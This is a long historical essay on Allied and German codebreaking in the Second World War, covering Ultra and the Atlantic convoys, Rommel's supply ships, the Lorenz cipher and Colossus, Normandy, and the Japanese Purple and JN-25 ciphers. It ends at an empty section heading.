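Total sinkings rose enormously, to 626,000 tons in June 1942, but mainly because the United States had entered the war, so they are a poor measure of the result. U-boats moved to the American coast, where the US Navy had not yet organized convoys. They hunted individually and needed few radio orders, so Bletchley would have had less to read in any case. Winn's staff had foreseen the first attack on American shipping and warned Washington, but the US Navy had no equivalent of the Admiralty's intelligence centre and made little use of the warning.

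A fairer comparison starts in July 1942, when the U-boats began returning to the convoy routes. Rohwer calculated the share of North Atlantic convoys that U-boats intercepted. This is a better measure than tonnage because evasive routing is meant to prevent interception.

| Period | Allied reading of U-boat messages | Convoys intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| June to August 1941 | Current | 4% |
| September to December 1941 | Short delays | 18% |
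| July to December 1942 | None until December | 34% |
| January 1943 | Resumed, often current | 20% |

An average of 24 U-boats were on the route in the second half of 1942, only a few more than a year earlier. In January 1943 there were 40, but they found a smaller share of the convoys.

The US Navy's history found a similar change. In December 1942, when the decrypts still came too late to use, every group of U-boats that Dönitz placed in front of an expected convoy made contact with it. In January and February 1943, he set out lines of U-boats for 16 expected convoys, and only four of those attempts made contact.

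The experiment is still imperfect because other conditions changed too. German codebreakers were reading far more Allied convoy messages in late 1942 than in 1941, which would have raised the interception rate even if Bletchley had kept the key. Exceptionally bad weather in the winter of 1942–43 also made convoys harder to find just as the decrypts returned. The blackout wasn't total, since Bletchley could still read messages from U-boats training in the Baltic and from the vessels that escorted U-boats in and out of port. Winn and his American counterpart, Kenneth Knowles, also became very good at guessing what Dönitz would do, so the comparison may understate what decrypts were worth over having no intelligence at all. Decrypts probably cut the chance of interception by about half when they were a day or two old, and by more when they were current.

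U-boats found 34 per cent of convoys in late 1942, but more than half of those convoys never faced an attack by more than two U-boats. Most of them escaped this because escorts took bearings on the shadowing U-boat's signals and drove it off.

### The German codebreakers

Dönitz had his own codebreaking service, the B-Dienst. Its main success was against Naval Cipher No. 3, which the British and American navies shared for convoy messages. The Germans had obtained the codebook, and they could usually read part of a message if they had two others that used the same stretch of the cipher's tables of added digits. They had plenty of material because every convoy generated the same routine announcements of sailing times, routes and meeting points.

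In December 1942 the B-Dienst was reading 80 per cent of the messages in this cipher, according to Keegan (2007) in *The Battle of the Atlantic*, and it sometimes knew of a convoy's movements 10 to 20 hours ahead. But Rohwer estimated that only 6 to 10 per cent of the German decrypts arrived in time to affect operations.

In February 1943 Bletchley and the B-Dienst, the German navy's codebreaking service, were both reading enemy signals about the westbound convoy ON 166. Bletchley read the orders for a German patrol line, and the Admiralty sent the convoy south of it. The B-Dienst then found the convoy's position, and Dönitz stretched his line to cover both of its possible routes. Bletchley read that order too, and the Admiralty turned the convoy further south. The B-Dienst learned the new direction, and Dönitz put four more U-boats across it. Bletchley decrypted this last order on 20 February,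 but by then one of the U-boats had sighted the convoy. Over six days and 1,100 miles the Germans sank 15 ships and lost two U-boats.

Some of Ultra's value in these months therefore lay in offsetting the B-Dienst's work. Beesly wondered what would have happened if Dönitz had never had its help. The Allies could have found out earlier by changing their cipher, but they didn't do so until they had proof that the Germans were reading it. American officers who read the U-boat messages began to suspect this after the battle for convoy ON 166. To prove it, they had to match a German message with the Allied signal behind it, but they did not normally receive the signals that rerouted convoys. They gained access to those files in May and found the matches. The new cipher came into force on 10 June, after the worst of the convoy battles was over.

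The Germans made the same mistake and never corrected it. Dönitz's signals experts assured him that Enigma was safe. When Allied aircraft and ships kept finding his U-boats, his staff blamed radar, and later suspected that the U-boats' own radar-warning receivers were giving off detectable signals. Real improvements in Allied radar and direction finding helped protect the secret by giving him a plausible explanation that didn't involve Enigma.

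### March to May 1943

Convoys largely failed to evade U-boats in March 1943. In the first twenty days, U-boats sank 40 of the 202 ships in four eastbound convoys. Rohwer thought the convoy system might have collapsed if losses had continued at that rate for another month or two.

One reason was that about 60 U-boats were now on the North Atlantic routes, so a detour around one patrol line could take a convoy straight into another. Hinsley thought this alone had made evasive routing impossible. The decrypts were also late. A change in German cipher procedure early in the month kept Bletchley from reading the signals for about ten days, while Dönitz was moving his patrol lines every day or two. In the month's worst battle, around convoys HX 229 and SC 122, he shifted his U-boats at the last minute, probably on information from the B-Dienst.

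Two months later, in May 1943, Dönitz was defeated. He was losing more than one U-boat a day, and on the 24th he withdrew them from the main convoy routes. Better codebreaking can't explain the change. By the US Navy's count, its codebreakers read U-boat messages within two days for 18 days of February, 8 of March, 12 of April and only 9 of May. Bletchley's own record may have been somewhat better, but the Navy's count for May was close to the count for March, the month of the disaster, and half the count for February.

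The escorts had changed far more. Very long-range aircraft, and small aircraft carriers sailing with convoys, closed the mid-ocean gap that earlier land-based planes had not been able to reach. Aircraft could defeat a U-boat without sinking it, because a U-boat was fast enough to overtake a convoy only on the surface. If it had to dive, it usually lost its chance to attack.

New radar with a ten-centimetre wavelength let ships and aircraft find surfaced U-boats in darkness or fog. In 1941, an escort's radar couldn't pick out a U-boat from the waves beyond four miles. Wolfpacks depended on U-boats reporting convoys by radio, and direction finders on the escorts could take a bearing on those reports. Support groups, which had no convoy of their own to guard, could go to a developing battle and stay to hunt U-boats.

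The Germans were also running short of skilled captains. In 1943 a tenth of the U-boats on operations accounted for half of the shipping sunk, so losing a few experienced crews mattered a great deal.

Historians disagree about how much of the credit belongs to Ultra. Rohwer ranked it first among the causes of the victory and thought the turning point would have come months later without it. Hinsley gives it sole credit for evasive routing but treats it as one of several causes of the spring offensive, which it made more effective by showing where to send the new forces. Gardner's *Decoding History* (1999) challenged accounts that explained the whole battle by decryption. *Derek Law's Bibliography* summarizes Gardner's view of Ultra as "a useful and very occasionally crucial tool". Hinsley's position fits the record best for May 1943.

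Decrypts alone could not stop the submarines that refuelled U-boats in mid-ocean. Early in 1943 the Allies often knew where these meetings would take place, which the US Navy's history calls a kind of Achilles heel, but for months they lacked the ships and aircraft to attack. From June, American carrier groups attacked the refuelling submarines and helped destroy most of the supply fleet. According to the same history, US forces sank about 63 U-boats from 1943 onwards with direct help from Ultra.

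This victory is also a less clear example of a technical team helping unchanged forces. Evasive routing in 1941 needed a plotting room, some telephones and a few dozen people who trusted one another, while the 1943 offensive was much closer to force transformation because it needed new kinds of unit, new aircraft and new tactics.

### Crete

Convoys could use decrypts to avoid the enemy, but the garrison of Crete had to stay and fight. In May 1941 Enigma decrypts gave its commander, Bernard Freyberg, the German plan for an airborne invasion in detail and well in advance. The Germans attacked on 20 May and took the island anyway. Stuart Milner-Barry of Hut 6 remembered it as "the greatest disappointment of the war" (Max Hastings, quoted in Milan 2016, *Enigma decrypts and the Battle of Crete*). Hastings, a historian, concludes that decrypts changed outcomes only when the troops and commanders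 on the spot were strong and capable enough to exploit them.

Richter points out in *Operation Mercury, the Invasion of Crete* that the defenders on Crete far outnumbered the attackers and had more heavy weapons. But they lacked air power, and many of their troops were in the wrong place, along the beaches instead of around the airfields that the Germans needed.

There are two explanations for this. Weapons and Warfare describes how Freyberg's staff misread a decrypt about a mountain division and concluded that it would come by sea, when it was due to arrive by air. The Spectator (1991) printed a second-hand account in which Freyberg was forbidden to move his men to the airfields because the move might have revealed that Britain was reading Enigma, and London would rather lose Crete than risk the secret. Both could be true, though the second rests on much weaker evidence. In Hinsley's view,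 the warning wasn't completely wasted, because the defenders inflicted very heavy losses on the victorious Germans.

### Rommel's supply ships

The German and Italian army in North Africa, which Erwin Rommel led in the field, received nearly all its fuel, ammunition and vehicles by sea. In June 1941 Bletchley broke the C38m, an Italian cipher machine used for messages about this shipping. Bletchley produced 600 decrypts of these messages in July 1941 and 4,000 in July 1942. They showed when almost every convoy would sail, and often which ships it included and its route. British forces could now go after particular ships instead of searching the sea for targets.

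The British still had to find and hit the ships. Hammond's *Air Power and the British Anti-Shipping Campaign in the Mediterranean, 1940-1944* describes how poorly equipped they were at the start. In June 1940 the only dedicated maritime strike aircraft in the region were 18 biplanes on one aircraft carrier, and British rules did not yet allow attacks on Italian merchant ships. Even in daylight, strike aircraft without technical aids found their targets only a third of the time.

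By mid-1941 the British had many more aircraft, and some carried radar. A search plane that found a convoy could switch on a radio beacon, codenamed Rooster, to guide the bombers in. The government had also made the campaign a priority and based a force of cruisers and destroyers on Malta, the British island between Sicily and Libya. Aircraft sank 24 merchant ships in the ten months to March 1941, then seven to eleven a month between June and November. It is hard to say how much of the increase was due to the decrypts, because they arrived along with these other improvements.

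Hinsley says that the sinking of Axis supply ships kept Rommel from resuming his advance before the British opened their offensive, Crusader, in November 1941. Before and during Crusader, losses rose from 20 to 50 per cent of the ships that sailed. By the end of the year the British had pushed Rommel back across eastern Libya to El Agheila.

Then the sinkings stopped almost at once, although Bletchley was still reading the Italian messages. Germany had moved an air corps from the Russian front to Sicily, and its bombers raided Malta 263 times in January 1942 alone. The island could no longer support an effective striking force, which, as Hinsley puts it, "cancelled out the value of the shipping decrypts". Bletchley produced more of them as the months went on, but for about half a year they achieved very little. Losing the means to act on decrypts hurt the Allies more here than losing the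 decrypts themselves did in the Atlantic in 1942, where they still had their escorts.

Malta recovered because Germany had to divert much of its air fleet to the summer campaign in southern Russia. *Il Mediterraneo quale elemento del Potere Marittimo (1996)*, the proceedings of an Italian conference on sea power, notes that the Axis could have kept its advantage only by continuing to bomb the island or by capturing it. The British brought in supplies and aircraft and resumed their attacks on Axis shipping. In the second half of August 1942 these attacks destroyed 33 per cent of the cargo sent to Rommel and 41 per cent of the fuel, and in October they sank 45 per cent of the cargo.

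### From Gazala to Alamein

While Malta was out of action, Rommel also had the better intelligence. From January to June 1942 the Germans read the cipher of the American military attaché in Cairo, who was reporting to Washington on British forces and plans. Rommel's own field intelligence was already better than the British army's. Bletchley had lost the German army's Enigma keys in early December 1941 and didn't recover one of them until April.

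Rommel surprised the British with an attack on 21 January and drove them back to Gazala, in eastern Libya, by 6 February. At the end of May he attacked again and won a major victory. Ultra had given a month's warning of this second attack but no information about how he would carry it out. For the first half of the battle, Bletchley was reading army messages at least a week late.

In June the intelligence advantage passed to the British. The Germans lost access to the attaché's messages, and Bletchley began to read both main army keys within about a day. But the local commanders lost Tobruk and retreated into Egypt before they had learned how to use so much material. From 11 July the British decrypted one especially useful key in Cairo to save time, a rare exception to the security rules.

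Claude Auchinleck, who commanded the British forces, believed that without Ultra "Rommel would certainly have got through to Cairo". Hinsley agrees, and his estimate of how much Ultra shortened the war rests partly on this retreat. Their view is plausible because the two sides were almost evenly matched then, so a few well-informed decisions could have changed the outcome. But both men may be biased, since Auchinleck was judging his own battle and Hinsley, a historian, had worked at Bletchley.

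At El Alamein in October the armies were no longer evenly matched, as the British had about five times Rommel's strength in tanks and in the air. They also knew his strength, fuel shortages and defensive preparations from Ultra, but Hinsley ranks their superior strength above Ultra as the cause of the victory. The two causes overlap somewhat, since decrypts had helped the British sink the supplies that Rommel was missing. Rommel then escaped westwards for well over a thousand miles, and Hinsley found it surprising that the Eighth Army failed to cut him off despite receiving a continuous stream of decrypts.

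The campaign against Axis shipping continued until the Axis surrender in Tunisia in May 1943, with mixed results at first. In one period that winter, 70,000 of the 88,000 tons loaded for Tunisia arrived, partly because bad weather hampered Allied attacks, and this was enough to supply a limited German offensive in January. But over the five months from December, the Allies sank 477 vessels, according to *The End in North Africa and the Shipping Crisis* (Hammond, 2020), and the Axis armies no longer received the minimum they needed.

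Hammond (2020), in *Sinking Feelings*, argues that this steady loss of ships was the key factor in the Allied victory in the Mediterranean. The Axis couldn't build, buy or seize ships as fast as it lost them, and eventually its whole supply network collapsed. On his account, a decrypt could deprive Rommel of a cargo and the Axis of a ship that could have made many later voyages, but only if an aircraft, submarine or warship was there to sink it.

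## The Lorenz cipher, Colossus and the Normandy landings, 1941 to 1945

German forces mostly used Enigma for messages at the level of an army or below. Between Berlin and the headquarters of armies and army groups, they increasingly used teleprinters, which send typed text as electrical pulses and print it at the other end. An attachment made by the Lorenz company enciphered the text automatically before radio transmission. Bletchley Park called the machine Tunny and named each radio link that used it after a fish. According to Hinsley, these links carried orders, intentions and assessments of the highest strategic value.

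### How the machine enciphered a letter

A teleprinter represents each letter by five pulses or gaps, which can stand as 1s and 0s. The Lorenz machine generated a second series of letters, the key stream, and added it to the message one digit at a time. The rule was that two equal digits give 0 and two different digits give 1. Tiltman, in *The "Tunny" Machine and Its Solution*, gives the example of a P in the message meeting an O in the key stream:

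| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message letter P | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Key stream letter O | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Transmitted letter C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Adding O to C gives P again, because a letter added twice cancels out. The receiving machine therefore only had to generate the same key stream and add it to the incoming ciphertext.

Twelve wheels produced the key stream. Each had between 23 and 61 pins, and the operator could set each pin to 1 or 0. At first the Germans kept the same pin patterns for a month or more, but they changed the starting positions of the wheels for every message. Someone who knew all the patterns would still have to search about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ possible combinations of starting positions.

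### Two messages with the same key stream

On 30 August 1941 a German operator in Vienna sent Athens two versions of one long message. He began both with the same twelve letters, HQIBPEXEZMUG, to show the recipient where to set the wheels. Bletchley could tell from the repeated letters that both messages used the same key stream.

Write M₁ and M₂ for the two messages and K for the key stream. Bletchley had intercepted M₁ + K and M₂ + K. Adding them together removes K:

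(M₁ + K) + (M₂ + K) = M₁ + M₂

A codebreaker can separate the two messages by guessing words. Tutte illustrates this with English text in *FISH and I*. The codebreaker tries LONDON at one place after another in the first message, until the matching letters of the second message come out as IMPENE. That suggests IMPENETRABILITY, and the rest of the word shows that the first message continues THOU ART.

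John Tiltman, an army officer and experienced codebreaker, did this with the Vienna messages. The two versions differed mainly in spacing and punctuation, so the text of one helped him predict the other. After about ten days he had read the shorter message to its end. He then added its plain text to the cipher text, which left 3,976 letters of key stream.

For several months nobody at Bletchley could find a pattern in them. The head of the research section then gave a copy to William Tutte, a Cambridge chemistry graduate who had turned to mathematics. Tutte had been trained to write out a cipher text in rows of equal length and look for repeats. He had little faith in the method but tried it because he "thought it best to seem busy".

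Tutte looked at only the first of each letter's five digits. If a wheel was producing these digits, patterns should recur at an interval equal to its number of pins. Messages began with groups of twelve letters, eleven of which seemed to have 25 possible values and the last only 23, so he wrote out the digits in rows of 575, which is 23 × 25. Few patterns lined up vertically, but many lined up on a diagonal, which meant the true interval was 574. He then tried 41, a factor of 574, and found even more repeats.

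A wheel with 41 pins was therefore moving one place for every letter. The first digit also depended on a second wheel, with 43 pins, which moved only for some letters. Tutte and his colleagues then found a similar pair of wheels behind each of the other four digits. The last two wheels controlled the irregular ones, which either all moved together or all stood still. By January 1942 Bletchley knew the machine's structure, although nobody there saw one until the end of the war.

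Rejewski had needed a spy's documents to reconstruct Enigma. Tutte worked from intercepted messages alone, but he too depended on German mistakes. The Germans had repeated a key stream, and their pin patterns on the irregular wheels contained too many long runs of the same digit. Tutte thought they would have got away with either mistake alone. They had corrected the patterns by the time Bletchley recovered its next long piece of key stream.

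### Tutte's statistical test

Bletchley began to read current Lorenz messages by hand in July 1942, relying on operators who reused starting positions and on the twelve letters at the head of each message. That October the Germans replaced the letters with a number that referred to a list in a book. In November Tutte found a way to work out starting positions from the ciphertext of a single message if Bletchley already knew the pin patterns.

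The test began with two of the five regular wheels, which had 41 and 31 pins and so 1,271 possible pairs of starting positions.

1. Take the first and second digits of every letter in the cipher text and add them together, which gives one long row of 0s and 1s.
2. Replace this with a record of changes. Write 1 wherever a digit differs from the next one, and 0 wherever it is the same.
3. Do the same with the digits that the two regular wheels would produce from one pair of starting positions.
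4. Count how often the two records agree. Repeat this for all 1,271 pairs and pick the one with the highest count.

The changes in the cipher text are the sum of the changes due to the regular wheels, the irregular wheels and the German text. An irregular wheel that stands still causes no change, and Tutte calculated that the irregular wheels would contribute a 0 about 70 per cent of the time. The German text would contribute a 0 about 60 per cent of the time, partly because operators habitually repeated certain characters. These two contributions cancel out when both are 0 or both are 1, which happens with a probability of

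0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54

At the correct starting positions, the two records therefore agree about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent at other positions. In a message of 5,000 letters, the correct pair of positions gives about 2,700 agreements, while a wrong pair gives about 2,500 on average. The highest count among the 1,270 wrong pairs should be about 2,615.

The small surplus exists because the irregular wheels moved together. Copeland (2004) points out in *Colossus Origins and Originators* that Tutte would have had nothing to exploit if the designer had let them move independently. But counting by hand was too slow, since someone making one comparison a second without a break would need more than ten weeks to test two wheels on one message.

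### Building Colossus

Max Newman, a Cambridge mathematician in the same section, proposed counting electronically. The first machine, Heath Robinson, arrived in June 1943. It read two loops of paper tape, one carrying the message and the other the wheel patterns, at up to 2,000 letters a second. The tapes had to stay exactly in step, which strained the paper.

Tommy Flowers led a group of about fifty at Dollis Hill in London, the research station of the Post Office, which also ran Britain's telephones. In February 1943 he suggested generating the wheel patterns electronically, so that the machine would need only the message tape. This required about 1,500 valves, or vacuum tubes, and many people expected that with so many, one would always be failing. Flowers knew from telephone equipment that valves rarely failed if they were left on.

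In the usual story, which Copeland based partly on interviews with Flowers, Bletchley didn't believe in the machine and Flowers built it anyway. In *Contextualizing Colossus*, Haigh and Priestley (2020) found letters from the time that contradict this. In March 1943 Newman called the proposal "basically the right sort of approach" and was glad that Dollis Hill would pursue both machines at once. Churchill's chief military adviser had already told the Post Office to give the Lorenz work whatever staff and materials it needed. The letters are better evidence than memories recorded decades later. Haigh and Priestley suspect that Flowers confused this project with his bitter quarrels over electronics for the Enigma bombes.

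The first Colossus completed trial runs on 8 December 1943. Flowers's diary shows that it reached Bletchley on 18 January 1944 and finished its first job on 5 February. It needed constant repair that month, but by March it was handling about 15 messages a day, compared with one for each Robinson.

The first Colossus read 5,000 letters a second. When the engineers tried higher speeds, the tape broke at about 9,700, and pieces flew off at nearly 60 miles an hour. Flowers (1983) explains in *The Design of Colossus* that his team therefore made the next version test five starting positions on each pass of the tape, which took 2,400 valves. At these speeds, the first version would need a little over twenty minutes to test all 1,271 pairs on a 5,000-letter message, and the second less than five. The first of the new machines was working on 1 June 1944, five days before the Normandy landings. Ten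 Colossus machines were operating when Germany surrendered, and engineers were preparing an eleventh.

Codebreakers mainly used Colossus to find the starting positions of the five regular wheels. Another team then worked out the remaining wheels by hand, and separate machines deciphered the message. *The Newmanry History* (1945), on Tony Sale's Codes and Ciphers website, records that Newman's section grew from 18 people in April 1943 to 325 two years later. Of these, 273 were members of the Women's Royal Naval Service, who ran the machines and prepared the tapes.

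This growth helped Bletchley keep up with German improvements. In August 1944 the Germans began to change all the pin patterns every day. Howard Campaigne, an American navy codebreaker who was about to leave for Bletchley, recalled a warning that Bletchley might never read the cipher again. Two months later it was reading more than ever, because it had "doubled and redoubled" the effort. Tutte had also shown that the patterns could be worked out from a long enough message, and his colleagues adapted Colossus to do this.

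American attempts to build similar machines suggest that the success of Colossus depended heavily on its engineers. The US Army began a machine called Freak in mid-1942, before anyone had thought of Colossus, and abandoned it two years later because its counters and memory never worked reliably. The US Navy planned twenty machines called Amber, but the first arrived only after the Allied victory. Haigh and Priestley credit the British success to the Post Office's long experience of building equipment that had to run day and night unattended.

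### From Kursk to the Normandy plans

Some Lorenz decrypts were valuable before Colossus existed. In April 1943 Bletchley read a German field marshal's assessment of Soviet forces around Kursk, where Germany was planning its summer offensive. Britain sent Stalin a report on 30 April that hid the source. A Soviet spy at Bletchley, John Cairncross, was also sending decrypts to Moscow. The Germans attacked on 4 July and gave up nine days later. Copeland, in *Colossus*, stresses that the Soviets had used more than two months of warning to build formidable defences. But the decrypt describes a heavy Soviet concentration near Kursk that German intelligence had noticed in March, so the British report can't have started the build-up.

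From the end of May 1943 Bletchley regularly read messages on the link between Berlin and Albert Kesselring, the German commander in Italy. Hinsley thought Ultra was rarely decisive in the fighting there. The one major exception, in his view, was in February 1944, when Ultra revealed the time, direction and scale of Kesselring's counter-attack on the Allied beachhead at Anzio. He believed this saved the beachhead.

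To invade France, the Allies needed to know how many good German divisions, especially armoured ones, could reach the beaches. In mid-1943, planners had set limits on the German strength they could accept. They couldn't learn from Ultra whether Germany would exceed those limits, because German forces in the west still sent their messages by land-line. In January 1944, evidence from agents, resistance groups, captured documents and aerial photographs led the Allies to double the length of the invasion front.

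Radio traffic in the west then began to increase. In January, Bletchley detected a Lorenz link between Berlin and the commander in the west, Gerd von Rundstedt. It named the link Jellyfish and broke it in March. *The Jellyfish radio teletype link* (2012) argues that the break came too late to have a strategic effect. That is fair for the size of the invasion, which the Allies had already increased, but late information could still change the plan. In the second half of May, Ultra showed reinforcements moving into Normandy and the Cherbourg peninsula, and the Allies altered the landings on and behind Utah beach.

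Before the invasion sailed, the Allies counted 58 German divisions in the west. They had identified and located these divisions accurately, except for two errors that affected the fighting. Ultra had shown that the 21st Panzer Division had moved to the Caen area in mid-May, but no source gave its exact position. Hinsley calls this the decisive factor in the Allied failure to take Caen on the first or second day. The Allies also didn't expect to find the 352nd Infantry Division, a good and partly mobile unit, on the coast, where it delayed the advance from Omaha and Gold beaches. These errors suggest what the Allies might have suffered if they had been wrong about the positions of many more divisions. Hinsley doubted that the landings could have succeeded without Ultra.

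The decrypts that produced this picture came from several ciphers, including those used for Japanese reports from Berlin to Tokyo, so Colossus deserves only part of the credit. Popular accounts give it more. Copeland wrote that intelligence from Colossus determined the exact timing of the landings, and the Otago Daily Times article *80th anniversary of secret code-breaking computer* credits Colossus with showing that the Allied deception plan had worked, "giving D-Day the go-ahead". Hinsley doesn't say that the decrypts set the date, but he partly supports the claim about the deception plan. By his account, the decrypts showed that the Germans remained very uncertain about the time and place, but also that they were increasingly worried about Normandy and inclined to expect an invasion in June.

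### The first days ashore

The Lorenz link to Rundstedt was unreadable when the troops landed on 6 June. Bletchley had no Ultra about the German army for the first 48 hours. It didn't read the new army Enigma keys regularly until 17 June, when the beachhead was already secure.

From 8 June, air force Enigma filled part of the gap, because air force liaison officers and parachute units were reporting on the ground battle. On the morning of 10 June, their messages revealed the location of the headquarters of Panzer Gruppe West, which controlled the German armoured striking force. Radio direction finding also helped identify it, according to Military History Now's *Ultra and Overlord* (2019). Allied aircraft bombed the headquarters later that day and wounded its commander, Leo Geyr von Schweppenburg. In Hinsley's view, this ended German hopes of a concentrated counter-attack that would split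 the beachhead. On 12 June, another warning helped the Americans repulse an attack south-west of Carentan.

Here the Allies got a result from a decrypt within hours, using aircraft they already had overhead. But the decrypt came from Enigma, which Bletchley had been reading for four years. Lorenz decrypts had mostly helped commanders before the battle, when they could still change their plans.

### Arnhem and the Ardennes

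As the Germans lost their landlines, they sent more messages by radio, and the volume of Ultra grew enormously after the Allies broke out of Normandy in August. But Hinsley thought Ultra was never again as valuable as it had been before.

In September 1944 the Allies dropped airborne troops to seize a series of bridges in the Netherlands, ending at Arnhem on the Rhine. A decrypt had indicated that panzer divisions would refit in Arnhem, and the Dutch resistance then reported SS panzer units refitting nearby. HistoryNet argues that commanders should have realized from these reports that the operation had little chance of success. Officers at Bernard Montgomery's headquarters who had access to Ultra didn't draw that conclusion. The two reports are easier to pick out in hindsight, and Hinsley more cautiously writes only that the Allies "might have avoided" the setback if they had considered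 Ultra more carefully.

He says the same of the German offensive in the Ardennes that December, which he ranks as a strategic reverse. By late 1944 British commanders had the secure channels for decrypts and the staff to interpret them that they had lacked in 1940, but they still misjudged what the Germans could do.

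## Codebreaking in the Pacific war, 1940 to 1945

The Japanese reports from Berlin that helped the Allies before the Normandy landings were sent to Tokyo in a machine cipher that the Americans called Purple. US Army codebreakers solved it in September 1940, more than a year before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, but the attack still surprised them. Six months after the attack, US Navy codebreakers working on the Japanese naval code JN-25 told Admiral Chester Nimitz where and when the Japanese fleet would strike next.

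### Purple

Japan's Foreign Ministry introduced the machine in February 1939 for its most important embassies, including Washington, London, Berlin and Rome. A plugboard divided the alphabet into groups of six and twenty letters. Stepping switches then scrambled each group separately. The six letters went through one set of 25 alphabets, and the twenty went through three such sets in succession.

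*Pearl Harbor Revisited* (Parker, 1994), a history published by America's National Security Agency (NSA), credits the Army's codebreakers with the solution. Two of them, Frank Rowlett and Robert Ferner, had partial texts by April 1939, because the new machine resembled an older one whose messages the Americans could already read. The group of twenty letters took much longer. According to the Army historian Bigelow, Rowlett's small team searched for a pattern in how the machine enciphered them, and Rowlett worked fourteen-hour days. Genevieve Grotjan, who had come from the Railroad Retirement Board a year earlier, found the pattern in September 1940.

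Nobody on the team had seen a Purple machine, but they now understood it well enough to have copies built at the Washington Navy Yard. The copies went to the Army and Navy in Washington, to the Philippines and to London, which received equipment originally meant for Hawaii. The key changed every day, and the Navy eventually learned to predict some keys from earlier ones. Laurance Safford, who had led the Navy's codebreakers, recalled in *A Brief History of Communications Intelligence in the United States* (1952) that all the important messages from Tokyo to Washington on 6 and 7 December 1941 used predicted keys. He wrote that the only delay was in decoding and translating them.

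### Why Purple did not prevent surprise

The diplomatic messages mostly concerned the negotiations in Washington, and by late November they showed clearly that the talks were failing. They contained no information about the movements of the Japanese fleet. The Navy Department warned its Pacific commanders on 24, 27 and 29 November that war was close, but most of the evidence pointed to the Philippines and Southeast Asia.

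Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the fleet at Pearl Harbor, received the warnings but no diplomatic decrypts after July 1941, because Washington wanted to protect the source. Parker doubts that the decrypts would have helped him in practice. In some of them, Tokyo asked Japanese agents to report on American warships in Hawaii, which might have worried Kimmel more than it worried Washington. But Tokyo was sending similar requests about Panama, Manila and the American west coast.

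Purple also took people away from the work that could have helped. The Navy and Army had agreed to split the diplomatic traffic, with the Army handling even days and the Navy odd days. By Safford's figures, in early December 1941 diplomatic work took up half of the Navy's Japanese translation, 30 per cent of its interception and direction finding, and 12 per cent of its decryption. He thought the 12 per cent understated the loss in decryption, because the Navy had assigned its "first team" in Washington to the diplomatic messages.

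Meanwhile, thousands of naval messages went unread. Navy codebreakers examined 26,581 Japanese dispatches after the war, according to *Pearl Harbor Revisited*. Between September 1945 and May 1946, they decoded and translated the important ones from the autumn of 1941. Parker believes that these would have revealed details of the force that attacked Pearl Harbor. That is plausible, although someone would have had to read the right messages within a few weeks and recognize what they meant. The Americans had put their best people on a source that the president and the State Department read eagerly, but it was the wrong one for learning about the attack force.

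### How JN-25 worked

The Japanese navy introduced JN-25 on 1 June 1939. Like the Allied convoy cipher that the B-Dienst read, it used a code book and a separate book of additives, which were digits added to the code groups. According to NSA (2021), the original code book had about 27,500 entries, and the additive book had 300 pages of 100 five-digit groups each.

Suppose a clerk wants to send "full stop". The code group is 50418, and the next additive in his book is 65358. He adds each pair of digits without carrying, so 5 + 6 gives 1 instead of 11:

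| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code group | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Additive | 6 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Transmitted group | 1 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 |

The recipient subtracts 65358 from 15766 without borrowing and gets 50418 back. He has to know where in the additive book the sender started, so each message included a disguised indicator of that place.

The system would have been extremely secure if clerks had used each page of the book only once and then burned it. But the Japanese navy sent so many messages that clerks used the same parts of the book repeatedly.

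### Recovering an additive

Codebreakers who had solved the indicators could write messages under one another so that all the groups in a column shared the same additive. They called this placing the messages "in depth". Here are three groups from one such column, along with the code groups that the codebreaker doesn't yet know:

| Transmitted group | Hidden code group | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 15766 | 50418 | Full stop |
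| 31181 | 76833 | *Maru*, used in the names of merchant ships |
| 06843 | 41595 | Commander-in-chief |

Subtracting the first transmitted group from the second, without borrowing, gives 26425. This is also the difference between 76833 and 50418, because the additive cancels out. A codebreaker who had already identified some common groups could keep a list of the differences between them. If 26425 was on the list, he could guess that the first message contained 50418 at this point. Subtracting 50418 from 15766 would give him the additive, 65358, which he could subtract from every other group in the column.

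The Japanese made the work easier by using only code groups whose digits add up to a multiple of three, such as 50418, whose digits add up to 18. This let a radio operator notice when he had copied a group wrongly, but it also let the codebreakers test a guessed additive. A codebreaker who tries 65359, which is wrong by one, turns 15766 into 50417. Those digits add up to 17, so he can reject the guess immediately.

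The correct additive always passes the test, but some wrong ones do too. One that is off by three in a single digit will pass for about 70 per cent of random groups. A mathematician, Donovan, in *Alan Turing, Marshall Hall, and the Alignment of WW2 Japanese Naval Intercepts*, used large random samples to work out how many of the 100,000 possible additives would survive:

| Different groups in the column | Average number of additives that pass | Columns with only one possible additive |
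|---|---|---|
| 7 | 148 | 0% |
| 10 | 21.7 | 3% |
| 16 | 2.7 | 42% |
| 20 | 1.6 | 68% |

With ten groups, the rule cuts 100,000 candidates to about 22. The codebreakers chose among these by looking at the code groups each one produced. An additive that turned several groups in the column into common words was probably right. Clerks seem to have used simple points systems, giving a point for each of the hundred most common code groups and further points if two neighbouring groups often occurred together.

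Machines did some of the arithmetic. In December 1942 Alan Turing visited a factory in Dayton, Ohio, that was making a device to subtract a trial additive from a whole column at once. The digits were white, red or blue according to their remainder when divided by three, so an operator could quickly see whether a group was valid. Bletchley had ordered a similar but less convenient machine in early 1940.

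After removing the additives, the codebreakers still had to work out the meaning of each five-digit code group, such as 50418. Routine messages helped, such as requests to enter port, medical reports and daily convoy positions. The Japanese register of naval officers helped them identify names. The Americans also began exchanging results with the British unit in Singapore. Both sides had recovered about the same number of groups, but in different parts of the codebook, so the exchange roughly doubled each side's total. Even so, NSA estimates that American codebreakers had recovered only about 2,000 groups by August 1941, mostly numerals and stock phrases.

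On 4 December 1941 the Japanese changed the additives but kept the code book. The American unit on Corregidor, an island fortress in the Philippines, proved this within two weeks because on two occasions Japanese operators had sent a message in code without the additives and then resent it with them a few hours later. All the earlier work on the meanings of code groups was therefore still valid. Safford thought it impossible to say how badly the war might have gone if the Japanese had changed the book as well. By the time the Japanese replaced these additives in late May 1942, the codebreakers had recovered 47,340 of the 50,000, according to Donovan.

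### Rochefort's unit and its partners

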